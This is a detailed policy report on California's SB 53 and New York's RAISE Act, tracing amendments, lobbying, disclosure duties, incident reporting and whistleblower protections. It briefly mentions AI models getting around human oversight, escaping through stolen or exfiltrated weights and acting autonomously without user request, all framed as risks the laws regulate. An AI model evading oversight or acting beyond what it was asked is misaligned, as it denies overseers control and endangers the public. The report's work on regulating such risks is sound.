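SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so cities and counties cannot go further than the state. San Francisco, for instance, could not require the audits that Wiener had dropped. A city could still regulate other uses of AI.

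Several losses were too detailed for the committee's list. The final bill dropped requirements that developers disclose whether they can promptly shut down a model, how far outsiders could reproduce their tests, and why they decided to release a model. The July version would also have made developers disclose how much access outside testers received and what limits the company had placed on them. The signed law requires them to disclose only the extent to which such testers were involved.

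### Which changes can be traced to someone

Many of the amendments match requests in the trade groups' July letter.

| Request in July | Result in September |
|---|---|
| Don't let the attorney general decide whom the law covers | Granted |
| Remove help with cyberattacks, and crimes with "limited human intervention", from the dangers covered | Largely granted |
| Don't count a "scheme, or course of conduct" as one catastrophe | Granted; only a single incident counts |
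| Exclude publicly available information and harm to which the model made no material contribution | Granted |
| Require less detail in safety protocols | Granted |
| Don't define contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules | Granted, but Wiener removed contractors' protection altogether, while the groups had suggested covering them under another term |
| Add an intent standard for false statements | Partly granted |
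| Allow more time to investigate before reporting an incident | Refused, though developers may amend a report later |
| Make clear that developers don't answer for other companies' changes to their models | No general rule added |
| Judge models by risk instead of developer size | Refused |

The overlap is too close to be a coincidence, and committee staff attributed the changes to opponents' concerns. But this letter may not have been the only cause. Individual companies may have made the same requests in private, and Newsom's staff may have adopted some of them as their own.

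The origin of the other changes is unknown. They include the removal of the audits, the $500 million threshold, the injury requirement for stolen weights, the exclusion of contractors, the flat $1 million maximum and the override of local rules. Billen's testimony narrows the source of the second round of amendments to Newsom's administration and unnamed stakeholders, but there is no similar evidence about the removal of the audits.

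The trade groups received most of the concessions in the table but kept their position of "oppose unless amended." The concessions did make their opposition much milder. At the hearing, their testimony against the bill took less than a minute to read, and Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber thanked Wiener for his work and referred legislators to her letter for the remaining concerns.

### What the signed law requires

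The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out the duties in the order in which a large developer would meet them.

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 computing operations, which means its duties begin before the model is finished. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model through rewards, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages.

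If its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, the company must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include:

- the thresholds at which it would consider a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and the safeguards it would then apply
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company
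- its use of outside testers
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft
- how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight.

The company must comply with the protocols it writes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. The July text required developers to "implement" their protocols, and the signed law adds "comply with", which makes the duty to follow them clearer.

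The developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model. The report must include basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer can put all this in a system card or model card. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can test it does not count as a release.

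The July rules on redacting trade secrets and security details still apply, and the developer must keep the full version for five years.

A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. The company can propose another reasonable schedule in writing.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report, which lets officials learn from the incident, gives the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This alert is meant to let officials stop the incident.

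A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can change or weaken the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore relax a safeguard, release a model under the revised framework and explain the change to the public four weeks later. It would still have to summarise its risk assessments on the day of release, so an attentive reader might notice the change then.

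Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The law does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, or where a developer cannot comply with both the law and its contract with a federal agency.

### The votes and the signing

The privacy committee approved the final text on 11 September by 12 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it the next day by 59 to 7, with 14 members not voting, according to LegiScan. The Senate's floor analysis lists the result as 45 to 7, probably a count taken before other members had added their votes. On the final count, SB 53 won 11 more Assembly votes than SB 1047 had.

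The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 13 September by 29 to 8. No senator had voted against the much smaller bill in May, so Wiener lost some support over the transparency rules even after he had trimmed them. Both final votes exceeded the two thirds needed to override a veto (54 in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate), which SB 1047 had not reached in the Assembly. The two-thirds majorities may have given Wiener a little more leverage, but legislators who vote for a bill don't always vote to overrule their own party's governor.

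The bill reached Newsom on 23 September, and he signed it six days later. In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, he said California had shown that it could protect its communities while the AI industry continued to thrive, and that the bill struck that balance. In his veto message a year earlier, he had called for severe consequences for bad actors, and the new law caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

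## Whistleblower protection for AI company employees, 2024 to 2026

SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Because Wiener dropped the independent audits, these employees are the state's main source of information about a developer's safety work, other than the developer itself. This protection stayed in the bill from the first draft to the signed text, but in early September 2025 Wiener narrowed who it covered and what they could report.

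### Why advocates kept the provision

In June 2024, while the California Legislature was considering SB 1047, 13 people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn About Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that uncontrolled AI systems could one day cause human extinction and called for an end to practices that discourage whistleblowing, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation.

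One of the signers, William Saunders, had resigned from OpenAI that February. At a US Senate hearing in September 2024, he described the company's non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise it. He said employees who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and those who signed could not tell anyone. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told the same hearing that a whistleblower stands alone against a rich company whose lawyers are ready to exploit the smallest mistake. Google had fired her after she protested against a colleague's dismissal.

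In a letter to legislators, SB 53's sponsors wrote that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know if a product seriously threatened public safety, but that their contracts might stop them from reporting it. Senate Judiciary Committee staff quoted the letter in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and added that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate AI models without inside information.

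Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, but few laws governed how a developer tested or released a powerful model. An employee who thought a model could help someone build a biological weapon would usually have had no violation to report. Newsom's working group gave the example of a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy, which may be dangerous but legal.

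The provision was also relatively easy to defend. Lofgren and Eshoo had offered to support it while opposing the rest of SB 1047. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports concerned insiders at AI companies, pointed out in *Some Thoughts on SB 53* that a ban on retaliating against staff places very little burden on a company. *More on SB 53*, a post critical of the bill in the newsletter Out of Control, attributed the large number of AI bills with such clauses to the leading labs' founding belief that their work might be catastrophic, which had spread into employee culture and activism.

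### How the protection changed from bill to bill

SB 1047 would have let employees report violations to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Public Press found that the bill would also have covered contractors, advisers and board members, as well as risks that had not yet caused harm. Because SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, warning about such a release would often have meant reporting illegal conduct. SB 53 has no such ban, so it had to protect warnings about danger separately.

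The working group suggested in June 2025 that legislators might protect good-faith reports about other activities as well as violations of the law. According to the Public Press, it also favoured including contractors and third parties for the "stronger accountability benefits".

| Text | Who was protected | What they could report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Violations of the bill and risks of serious harm |
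| SB 53, March 2025 | Employees, contractors, officers and board members | A risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; false statements about how the developer managed such risks |
| SB 53, July 2025, with the committee's amendments | All employees and officers, plus contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk, with the casualty threshold lowered to more than 50; violations of the transparency rules |
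| SB 53 as signed | Covered employees only | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk; violations of the transparency rules |

The July text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in its analysis, also covered outside firms that a developer hired to assess or manage catastrophic risk. It would have barred the developer from using a contract to stop such a firm or its employees from going to the attorney general. It did not forbid the developer to drop the firm afterwards.

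Between 2 and 5 September, Wiener removed contractors, advisers and board members from the bill, along with the clause on outside firms. He also limited the new protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This limit has received less attention than the removal of contractors, but it affects most of a developer's own staff. But the signed law forbids retaliation by any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, while the July text applied only to large developers.

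#### Who asked for the cuts

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had asked for limits in July. They feared that whistleblowers could damage a company's reputation and expose its trade secrets. They complained that even a definition restricted to people who work on serious risks might include everyone who tests a model. They also argued that calling contractors "employees" could later cause disputes about contractors' legal status, and suggested the term "covered person" for both groups. Wiener adopted the word "covered" but excluded contractors.

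In September the same groups objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry. They argued that existing law was enough, citing a California rule on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Neither law covers the risks of AI models very well, because a model that could help a terrorist is not an unsafe working condition and Sarbanes-Oxley mainly concerns fraud against investors.

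The Public Press tried to find out who had obtained the final wording. Wiener told its reporter that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from dozens of groups but withheld any direct communications with Wiener's office. His staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance".

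Sunny Gandhi of Encode came closest to explaining the cuts. He told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the economic harm and bad publicity that could result if protected insiders revealed proprietary information. He did not name the companies, but his account makes industry pressure the most likely cause.

### What the signed law protects

The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, protects a covered employee who reports either of two things:

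- a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken any law
- a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own frontier AI framework.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of these. The developer may not retaliate or use a policy or contract to prevent the report. A non-disparagement agreement therefore cannot stop a covered employee from reporting to the attorney general, though it could still stop them from criticising the company in public.

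The law also limits who can receive a protected report. An employee can go to the attorney general (including through an existing telephone hotline), a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists are not on the list. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI found no explicit protection for going public, even when danger is imminent, and warned that "federal authority" might not include members of Congress. The AI Whistleblower Initiative had wanted protection for going public when the official channels failed, and cited the Right to Warn letter as a precedent.

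SB 53's whistleblower rules use slightly broader definitions than the rest of the law. A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including smaller ones that the developer's published framework does not have to cover.

#### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report.

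SB 53 requires the reporting channel to follow a "reasonable" process but doesn't define the word, so a company could put its own lawyers in charge. The law doesn't forbid the company from working out who sent a report, which may not be hard when only a small team can use the channel. The Institute for Law & AI also noted that employees may use the channel on the basis of a good-faith belief but need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry and is then identified could lose their job without a claim under SB 53.

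Reports to state officials have some confidentiality protections, though the institute wrote that they carry no requirement of confidentiality. The older law that created the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Neither rule guarantees anonymity once an investigation is under way.

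#### Remedies

An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons without the report. This helps employees because a company usually knows much more than they do about why it fired someone.

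Retaliation cases can take years, so SB 53 lets an employee ask a judge for a temporary order before the case is decided. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force while the company appeals.

An employee who wins a lawsuit under SB 53 can recover legal fees, but lawyers and researchers disagree about what other remedies are available. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Princeton researcher Luskin (2025) noted that SB 53 does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and predicted litigation over them. The Institute for Law & AI and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, both believe that employees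 can seek damages. Their view seems more likely to prevail, because SB 53 adds its remedies to those in other laws.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for certain violations, but retaliation against a whistleblower is not one of them. Under the existing Labor Code, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each retaliation violation. That amount is trivial for a large frontier developer, so only a lawsuit is likely to deter one.

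A protected report may also achieve little. If a company is doing something dangerous but legal, the attorney general can pass the report on to other officials but has no clear power to stop the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative had recommended giving the hotline's staff the technical capacity to judge complex claims about AI, but the signed law does not provide for this.

### Employees outside the safety team

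SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 in place for everyone else. Under that section, any employee in California can report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to correct it. SB 53 made this protection more useful by making several kinds of unsafe or dishonest conduct illegal for the first time. If a company misstates its test results or hides a critical safety incident, any of its employees can now report that as a violation. The Institute for Law & AI considered this increase in reportable safety issues the law's major success on whistleblowing.

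The distinction between a danger and a violation therefore decides many cases. Three hypothetical people at the same large developer show how.

#### A safety evaluator

A safety evaluator employed by the company finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, and her managers plan to release it the following week. She is clearly a covered employee because her job is to assess this kind of risk.

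An employee can go to the attorney general before a model's release if she has reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger and could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. The company need not have broken any law. If it also skipped a safeguard that its published framework promised, she can report that as a violation without estimating how many people might die.

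SB 53 would not protect an employee who reports that she expects an attack to injure 20 people if the company has followed its framework. It also would not protect a warning that criminals could direct the model to carry out a huge cyberattack, because a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

#### A contracted red-teamer

Red-teamers attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. If a developer hires one through an outside firm and he discovers a flaw, SB 53 does not protect him because he is not the developer's employee. In September, committee staff named red-teamers and auditors as people the amended bill left out.

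Section 1102.5 does not cover contractors either. If an outside firm employs a red-teamer, the law may stop that firm from punishing him for reporting a violation, but it would not stop the developer from cancelling the firm's contract. He could argue in court that the developer was also his employer. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this argument might succeed for contractors who spend all their time at one company on long contracts. Greenberg Traurig pointed to California's broad joint-employer rules and advised AI developers to make sure their contractors' practices also comply.

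A contractor can still report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, as any member of the public can. But an unreleased model that has not yet harmed anyone would probably not count as an incident, and SB 53 would not protect the contractor from losing the work. The July version of the bill would have barred developers from retaliating against contractors who worked on catastrophic risk and from using contracts to silence their firms.

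#### An engineer on another team

An engineer who maintains an AI company's computers might see that a model failed a safety test that the company claimed it passed in its published transparency report. The company would probably have made a false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits. The engineer would not need to be a covered employee to report it under section 1102.5.

If the transparency report is accurate and the engineer simply believes the model is too dangerous to release, section 1102.5 does not apply, because the company has broken no law. SB 53 protects warnings about danger only when they come from covered employees. Luskin suggests the engineer might still have a claim under a California court doctrine against firings that violate public policy, but that would be an uncertain basis for risking a career.

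An engineer who helps secure a model's weights might argue that he is a covered employee. The whistleblower rules count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only a loss of property, and he is arguably responsible for addressing that risk. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that a substantial share of a lab's employees could qualify on this reading, while a narrow reading would cover only the people who work on catastrophic risks. The courts may have to decide, and an engineer deciding now whether to report a concern can't know which reading they will adopt.

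It is also unclear whether he could use the anonymous channel. SB 53 only requires large developers to open it to covered employees, though a company could let everyone use it.

### Encode's defence and its critics

Some groups that supported SB 53 regretted the final wording of its whistleblower protections. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers in technology cases, told the Public Press that her group found the narrower scope "concerning". She argued that the broadest possible definition best protects whistleblowers and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, who had backed an early draft partly for its broad whistleblower rules, complained that the final version covered only certain people and certain threats.

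Gandhi defended the result, telling the Public Press that if too many people had access to the protections, more might use them unfairly against the companies. He said Encode had tried to balance protecting the public with the labs' wish to keep their trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private".

This defence is weaker than it first appears. No version of SB 53 protected people who took secrets to the press. To be protected, employees had to report to officials or inside the company, and the July text already exempted those reports from public records requests. The AI Whistleblower Initiative also estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people would be in a position to report the risks the bill covered. The trade secret concern makes more sense for contractors, who may work for several competing labs, but Wiener could have kept them covered under the separate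 term the trade groups had proposed.

Gandhi's argument is better understood as political. If companies were threatening to oppose the bill over this clause, Encode may have had to choose between narrow protection and none. The available accounts do not show whether any company made that threat.

Out of Control argued that even the narrow version went too far, because an employee facing a layoff could file a weak complaint, obtain a temporary order and block the layoff for months. The newsletter also warned that quarterly briefings for directors would create records that lawyers could use in other suits against the company, so managers would focus on protecting themselves. It proposed requiring stronger evidence that the employee's report had caused the dismissal, and keeping the briefings confidential in other lawsuits.

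A few employees could bring opportunistic claims, because "reasonable cause" is a low bar for a court order. But even while an order is in force, the law lets a company discipline or dismiss an employee for reasons unrelated to the retaliation claim. Only covered employees can use these rules, which also limits the damage a company could suffer.

Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about unsafe practices that may be legal. The Public Press replied that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways had protected such reports for years, and that those laws also cover contractors. California's health care law also protects reports of unsafe conditions that break no rule. Wiener's description is fair only in the sense that California's general whistleblower law had never protected such reports.

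Luskin preferred the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, without requiring a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. SB 53 does not say whether it covers former employees. This omission matters because Saunders and other signers of the Right to Warn letter had already left their companies when they spoke out.

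### Does protection begin only after harm?

The Public Press reported that SB 53 protects employees only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. Its comparison table marked reports made before harm occurs as "not protected", which contradicts both the law and the table's own entry for predicted catastrophes.

Under SB 53's whistleblower rules, a safety evaluator can report a danger before any harm has occurred. The rules cover dangers resulting from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk. Confusion on this point probably comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, since three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have occurred. But the whistleblower rules use that definition only to determine which employees are covered.

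Rosenberg's more careful objection was that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a particular risk would cause at least the required amount of damage. This too overstates the burden, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The Institute for Law & AI called the standard friendly to whistleblowers and concluded that it encourages them to come forward before harm occurs. When asked whether the law covered reports made before harm, Wiener correctly answered that he thought it would be "before or after".

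The critics' concern about uncertainty is still valid, because engineers often notice a model behaving strangely long before anyone can estimate how many people it might hurt. The AI Whistleblower Initiative asked what would happen if an employee reported a risk of $1 billion in damage and experts later put it at $500 million. The wording seems to protect the employee if the original belief was reasonable, but the initiative wanted the law to make this explicit. Employees with financial obligations and no lawyer may well keep quiet if they are unsure whether they are protected.

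The claim that protection comes too late is often correct for dangers below the catastrophic threshold. The threshold excludes a danger to exactly 50 people, as well as separate incidents that together might kill hundreds. To be protected when reporting these dangers, an employee has to find a violation, and some violations happen only after people have been hurt. For example, a developer doesn't have to report a loss of control until it has caused death or injury, so hiding a near miss is not a violation an employee can report.

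The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Luskin compared this with the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were legal but harmed people's health. The exclusion could matter because the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

### The RAISE Act's missing clause

New York's RAISE Act also once had a whistleblower clause. The California committee's staff compared the two bills in 2025 and said the clause protected employees and contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation. They cited version A of the bill, which may not be the text that New York legislators passed in June.

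Under the final RAISE Act, New York relies instead on its existing whistleblower law, the Public Press reported. That law protects workers who reasonably believe that something poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to the Institute for Law & AI, it also covers contractors, and a significant danger to even one person is enough to meet the standard.

New York's general whistleblower law protects more people, and against more dangers, than the whistleblower clause in SB 53 that California's advocates fought to keep. A contracted red-teamer or a worried engineer would have a much better case in New York, but would not have SB 53's anonymous channel or monthly updates, since the RAISE Act had no equivalent. New York's law is also of little use to someone employed in San Francisco, where much of the industry works, because a state's labor law generally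 covers only people who work in that state.

### The protections in 2026

SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect on 1 January 2026. Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to update their policies and contracts, and to check that any action they took against a covered employee was not retaliation.

The rules may have reached few companies at first. As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. By that count, OpenAI, whose non-disparagement agreement Saunders had described, was the only developer known to need an anonymous reporting channel. Companies do not always disclose how much computing power they use, so others may already have met the threshold.

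The first official figures are due in 2027, when the attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of covered employees' reports, with identifying details removed. The summaries will leave out concerns that employees raised only with managers or through the anonymous channels, and SB 53 does not require them to include reports from other employees under section 1102.5.

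## New York's RAISE Act up to its passage in June 2025

By January 2025, four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Alex Bores had drafted a New York bill to revive some of its ideas. MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces* reported on the unpublished draft, which Bores hoped would answer many of the criticisms of the California bill. He introduced it in the State Assembly on 5 March, and Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the State Senate on 27 March. At the time, Wiener's SB 53 contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, so New York had the more ambitious bill for most of that spring.

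The legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June. By then the sponsors had cut two of Bores's four original demands, including independent audits, but kept a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

### How Bores and Gounardes presented the bill

In a memo published with the bill, Bores wrote that AI companies needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flagged risks, and disclose major security incidents. He called this "the bare minimum that New Yorkers expect", according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025). MultiState added a fifth item from the bill, "don't deploy unsafe models".

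Bores wrote that the bill "tries to reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all". Gounardes presented it more as a product safety measure. On the day the bill passed, he asked in a New York State Senate press release, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags.

Both men also had to contend with earlier criticism of California's SB 1047. Gounardes told TechCrunch (*New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*) that he had designed the RAISE Act not to chill innovation among startups and academic researchers, as critics had often said SB 1047 would. The act's spending threshold excluded nearly all startups, and it exempted universities doing academic research.

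The RAISE Act's sponsors had a reason to hurry because Republicans in Congress were seeking a ten-year block on state AI laws. More than 50 New York legislators joined Kristen Gonzalez, chair of the State Senate's technology committee, in a letter to the Speaker of the House opposing the plan, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*.

### Which safety groups took part

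Encode has the best-documented role. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, worked on both the RAISE Act and SB 1047, according to the TechCrunch article *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. He said the RAISE Act was designed to address criticisms of earlier AI safety bills. "Worked on" could mean drafting, advising or lobbying, so it is hard to credit Encode with any particular clause.

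It is unclear what part, if any, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund played in the RAISE Act. The printed bills name only legislators, and the sponsors' press release on the bill's signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), credits no outside group. This does not rule out either organisation's involvement. California's committee analyses make the same question much easier to answer for SB 53.

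The bill also had supporters outside the AI safety movement. Accountable Tech (2025), which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, backed it along with youth activists from around the country. According to the New York State Senate, the state labour federation, Common Sense Media and the Electronic Privacy Information Center joined Bores and Gounardes at a press event. The event promoted several AI bills, so these groups may not all have supported this one.

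### What the sponsors cut before the vote

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a coalition letter against the bill, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The signers objected to regulating models before release and singled out the annual independent audits. They also warned that developers might need approval before introducing a model, although neither the March bill nor the amended June texts required any.

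The sponsors amended the bill twice. The table compares its three versions: the March text (the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), the New York State Senate's version of 3 June, and the final version of 9 June (the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

| Provision | 5 March | 3 June | 9 June, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
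| Independent audits | Every year, with a redacted report published | Same | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and some contractors | Same | None |
| Duties before training a first large model | Write and publish a safety protocol | Write one and send it to the state | None |
| Detail in the protocol | Enough for an outsider to check compliance | Same | No such requirement |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of the developer's total training compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | Same |
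| Crimes committed by a model | With "limited human intervention" | Same | With "no meaningful human intervention" |
| Smaller models distilled from a frontier model | All | All | Only if they cost more than $5 million in computing |
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The change in penalties favoured the biggest companies. The March text's percentage limits and the June text's fixed limits are equal for a developer that has spent $200 million on computing. A developer that had spent $2 billion would have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation under the March text, but up to $10 million under the June text.

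The audits were the largest cut. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reported concerns about their cost and effectiveness. Industry pressure probably played a part, given the coalition's letter. Bores had emphasised audits and whistleblower protection when he promoted the bill on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, but he gave up both. His office explained that New York's labour law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower clause, but there was no such substitute for the audits.

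Legislative staff in California also missed the cut. When the Assembly's privacy committee added audits to SB 53 in July, its staff cited the RAISE Act's audit requirement, which New York had dropped five weeks before.

#### The votes

New York's constitution normally requires a bill to be in print in its final form for three days before a vote. The sponsors published the final amended text on 9 June, and the legislature planned to adjourn on 12 June, which left legislators no time to make further changes.

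Both chambers passed the bill on 12 June, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025). IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* called the Senate vote near-unanimous. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists 17 Senate sponsors, including two Republicans, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo. The bill had 48 sponsors in the Assembly, according to Open States' *A 6453* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) reported that the bill passed despite opposition from the tech industry.

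The Senate voted first, and the Assembly then substituted the Senate's bill for its own. According to MultiState, if the Assembly had passed the bill first, legislative rules would have required it to go to the governor within 45 days. Because the Senate went first, the sponsor could ask for the bill to be held until Governor Hochul requested it, which left months for bargaining.

### What the legislature passed

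#### Who was covered

The June text covered a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Developers had to calculate the cost at average published American cloud prices, so a company could not get under the threshold by claiming that its own chips were cheap. Only the final training run counted, not experiments or failed attempts.

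The bill had no revenue test, so it would have covered a startup that spent $200 million of its investors' money training a model, even before the startup sold anything. SB 53 would exempt the same company from most of the duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

Models made by distillation (training a smaller model on the output of a larger one) also counted as frontier models if their computing cost more than $5 million. MultiState connected this clause to DeepSeek, which OpenAI has accused of distilling OpenAI's models. The clause would have applied to DeepSeek only if the company had also spent more than $100 million on frontier models overall. It would mainly have covered the cheaper versions that large American companies make of their own flagship models.

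Observers disagreed about how many companies the bill would cover. MultiState expected it to apply to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, while TechCrunch wrote that the bill's threshold of $100 million in computing costs was seemingly more than any available model had needed. Companies rarely publish these costs, so neither could be sure.

The bill applied to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. A company in San Francisco would therefore have to withdraw its models from New York to avoid it.

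#### Safety protocols and incident reports

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have had to write, carry out and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe "reasonable" protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if carried out successfully. It also had to describe the developer's cybersecurity and testing, and name senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer could redact the public copy to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a nearly complete copy.

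The developer also had to review the protocol every year and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not knowingly make false or materially misleading statements in these documents.

The bill required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the homeland security division within 72 hours of learning of it, or of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it had happened. Safety incidents included actual critical harm. They also included stolen or escaped model weights, unauthorised use, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, but only if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

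Unlike under SB 53 as signed, nobody had to be hurt before a developer reported stolen model weights.

#### The ban on unsafe release

The bill required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred them from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create" such a risk. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a serious crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

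The RAISE bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) summarised this too broadly as a ban on models with catastrophic risk, since a developer could still release a model if the risk was reasonable. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so a judge would have had to weigh the danger against the precautions and perhaps the model's benefits.

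Under the bill's text, the ban could apply even if the developer had not itself determined that its model was too dangerous. A developer that tested carelessly and missed a serious danger could therefore have broken the law by releasing the model. MultiState described the ban as applying only to models that the developer had determined to be too dangerous. Under that reading, the careless developer would not have broken the law, and companies would have had a reason to test less thoroughly.

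The ban also covered much of a company's own use of a model, because the bill defined "deploy" to include any use except training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law.

The sponsors narrowed developers' responsibility for crimes that other people commit with their models. Under the March text, a developer whose model was used to make a nerve agent that killed 200 people would have been responsible if its work had made the attack substantially easier or more likely. The June text required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor, that the attack be reasonably foreseeable, and that better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This partly addressed the open-source developers' main objection to SB 1047.

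#### Enforcement

Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, depending on severity. The attorney general could also seek a court order, for example to stop the release of a dangerous model. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, although Bloomberg Law wrote that developers would be "liable for threats to public safety". It left existing law in place, so victims could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim.

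### Closer to SB 1047 or to SB 53?

MultiState called the RAISE Act "primarily a transparency bill", which describes most of its pages. But its strictest duties came from SB 1047.

| Feature | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main size test, besides 10^26 operations | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $100 million in training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
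| Published safety plan | Had to meet a duty of reasonable care | Had to describe reasonable protections | Developer sets its own standard |
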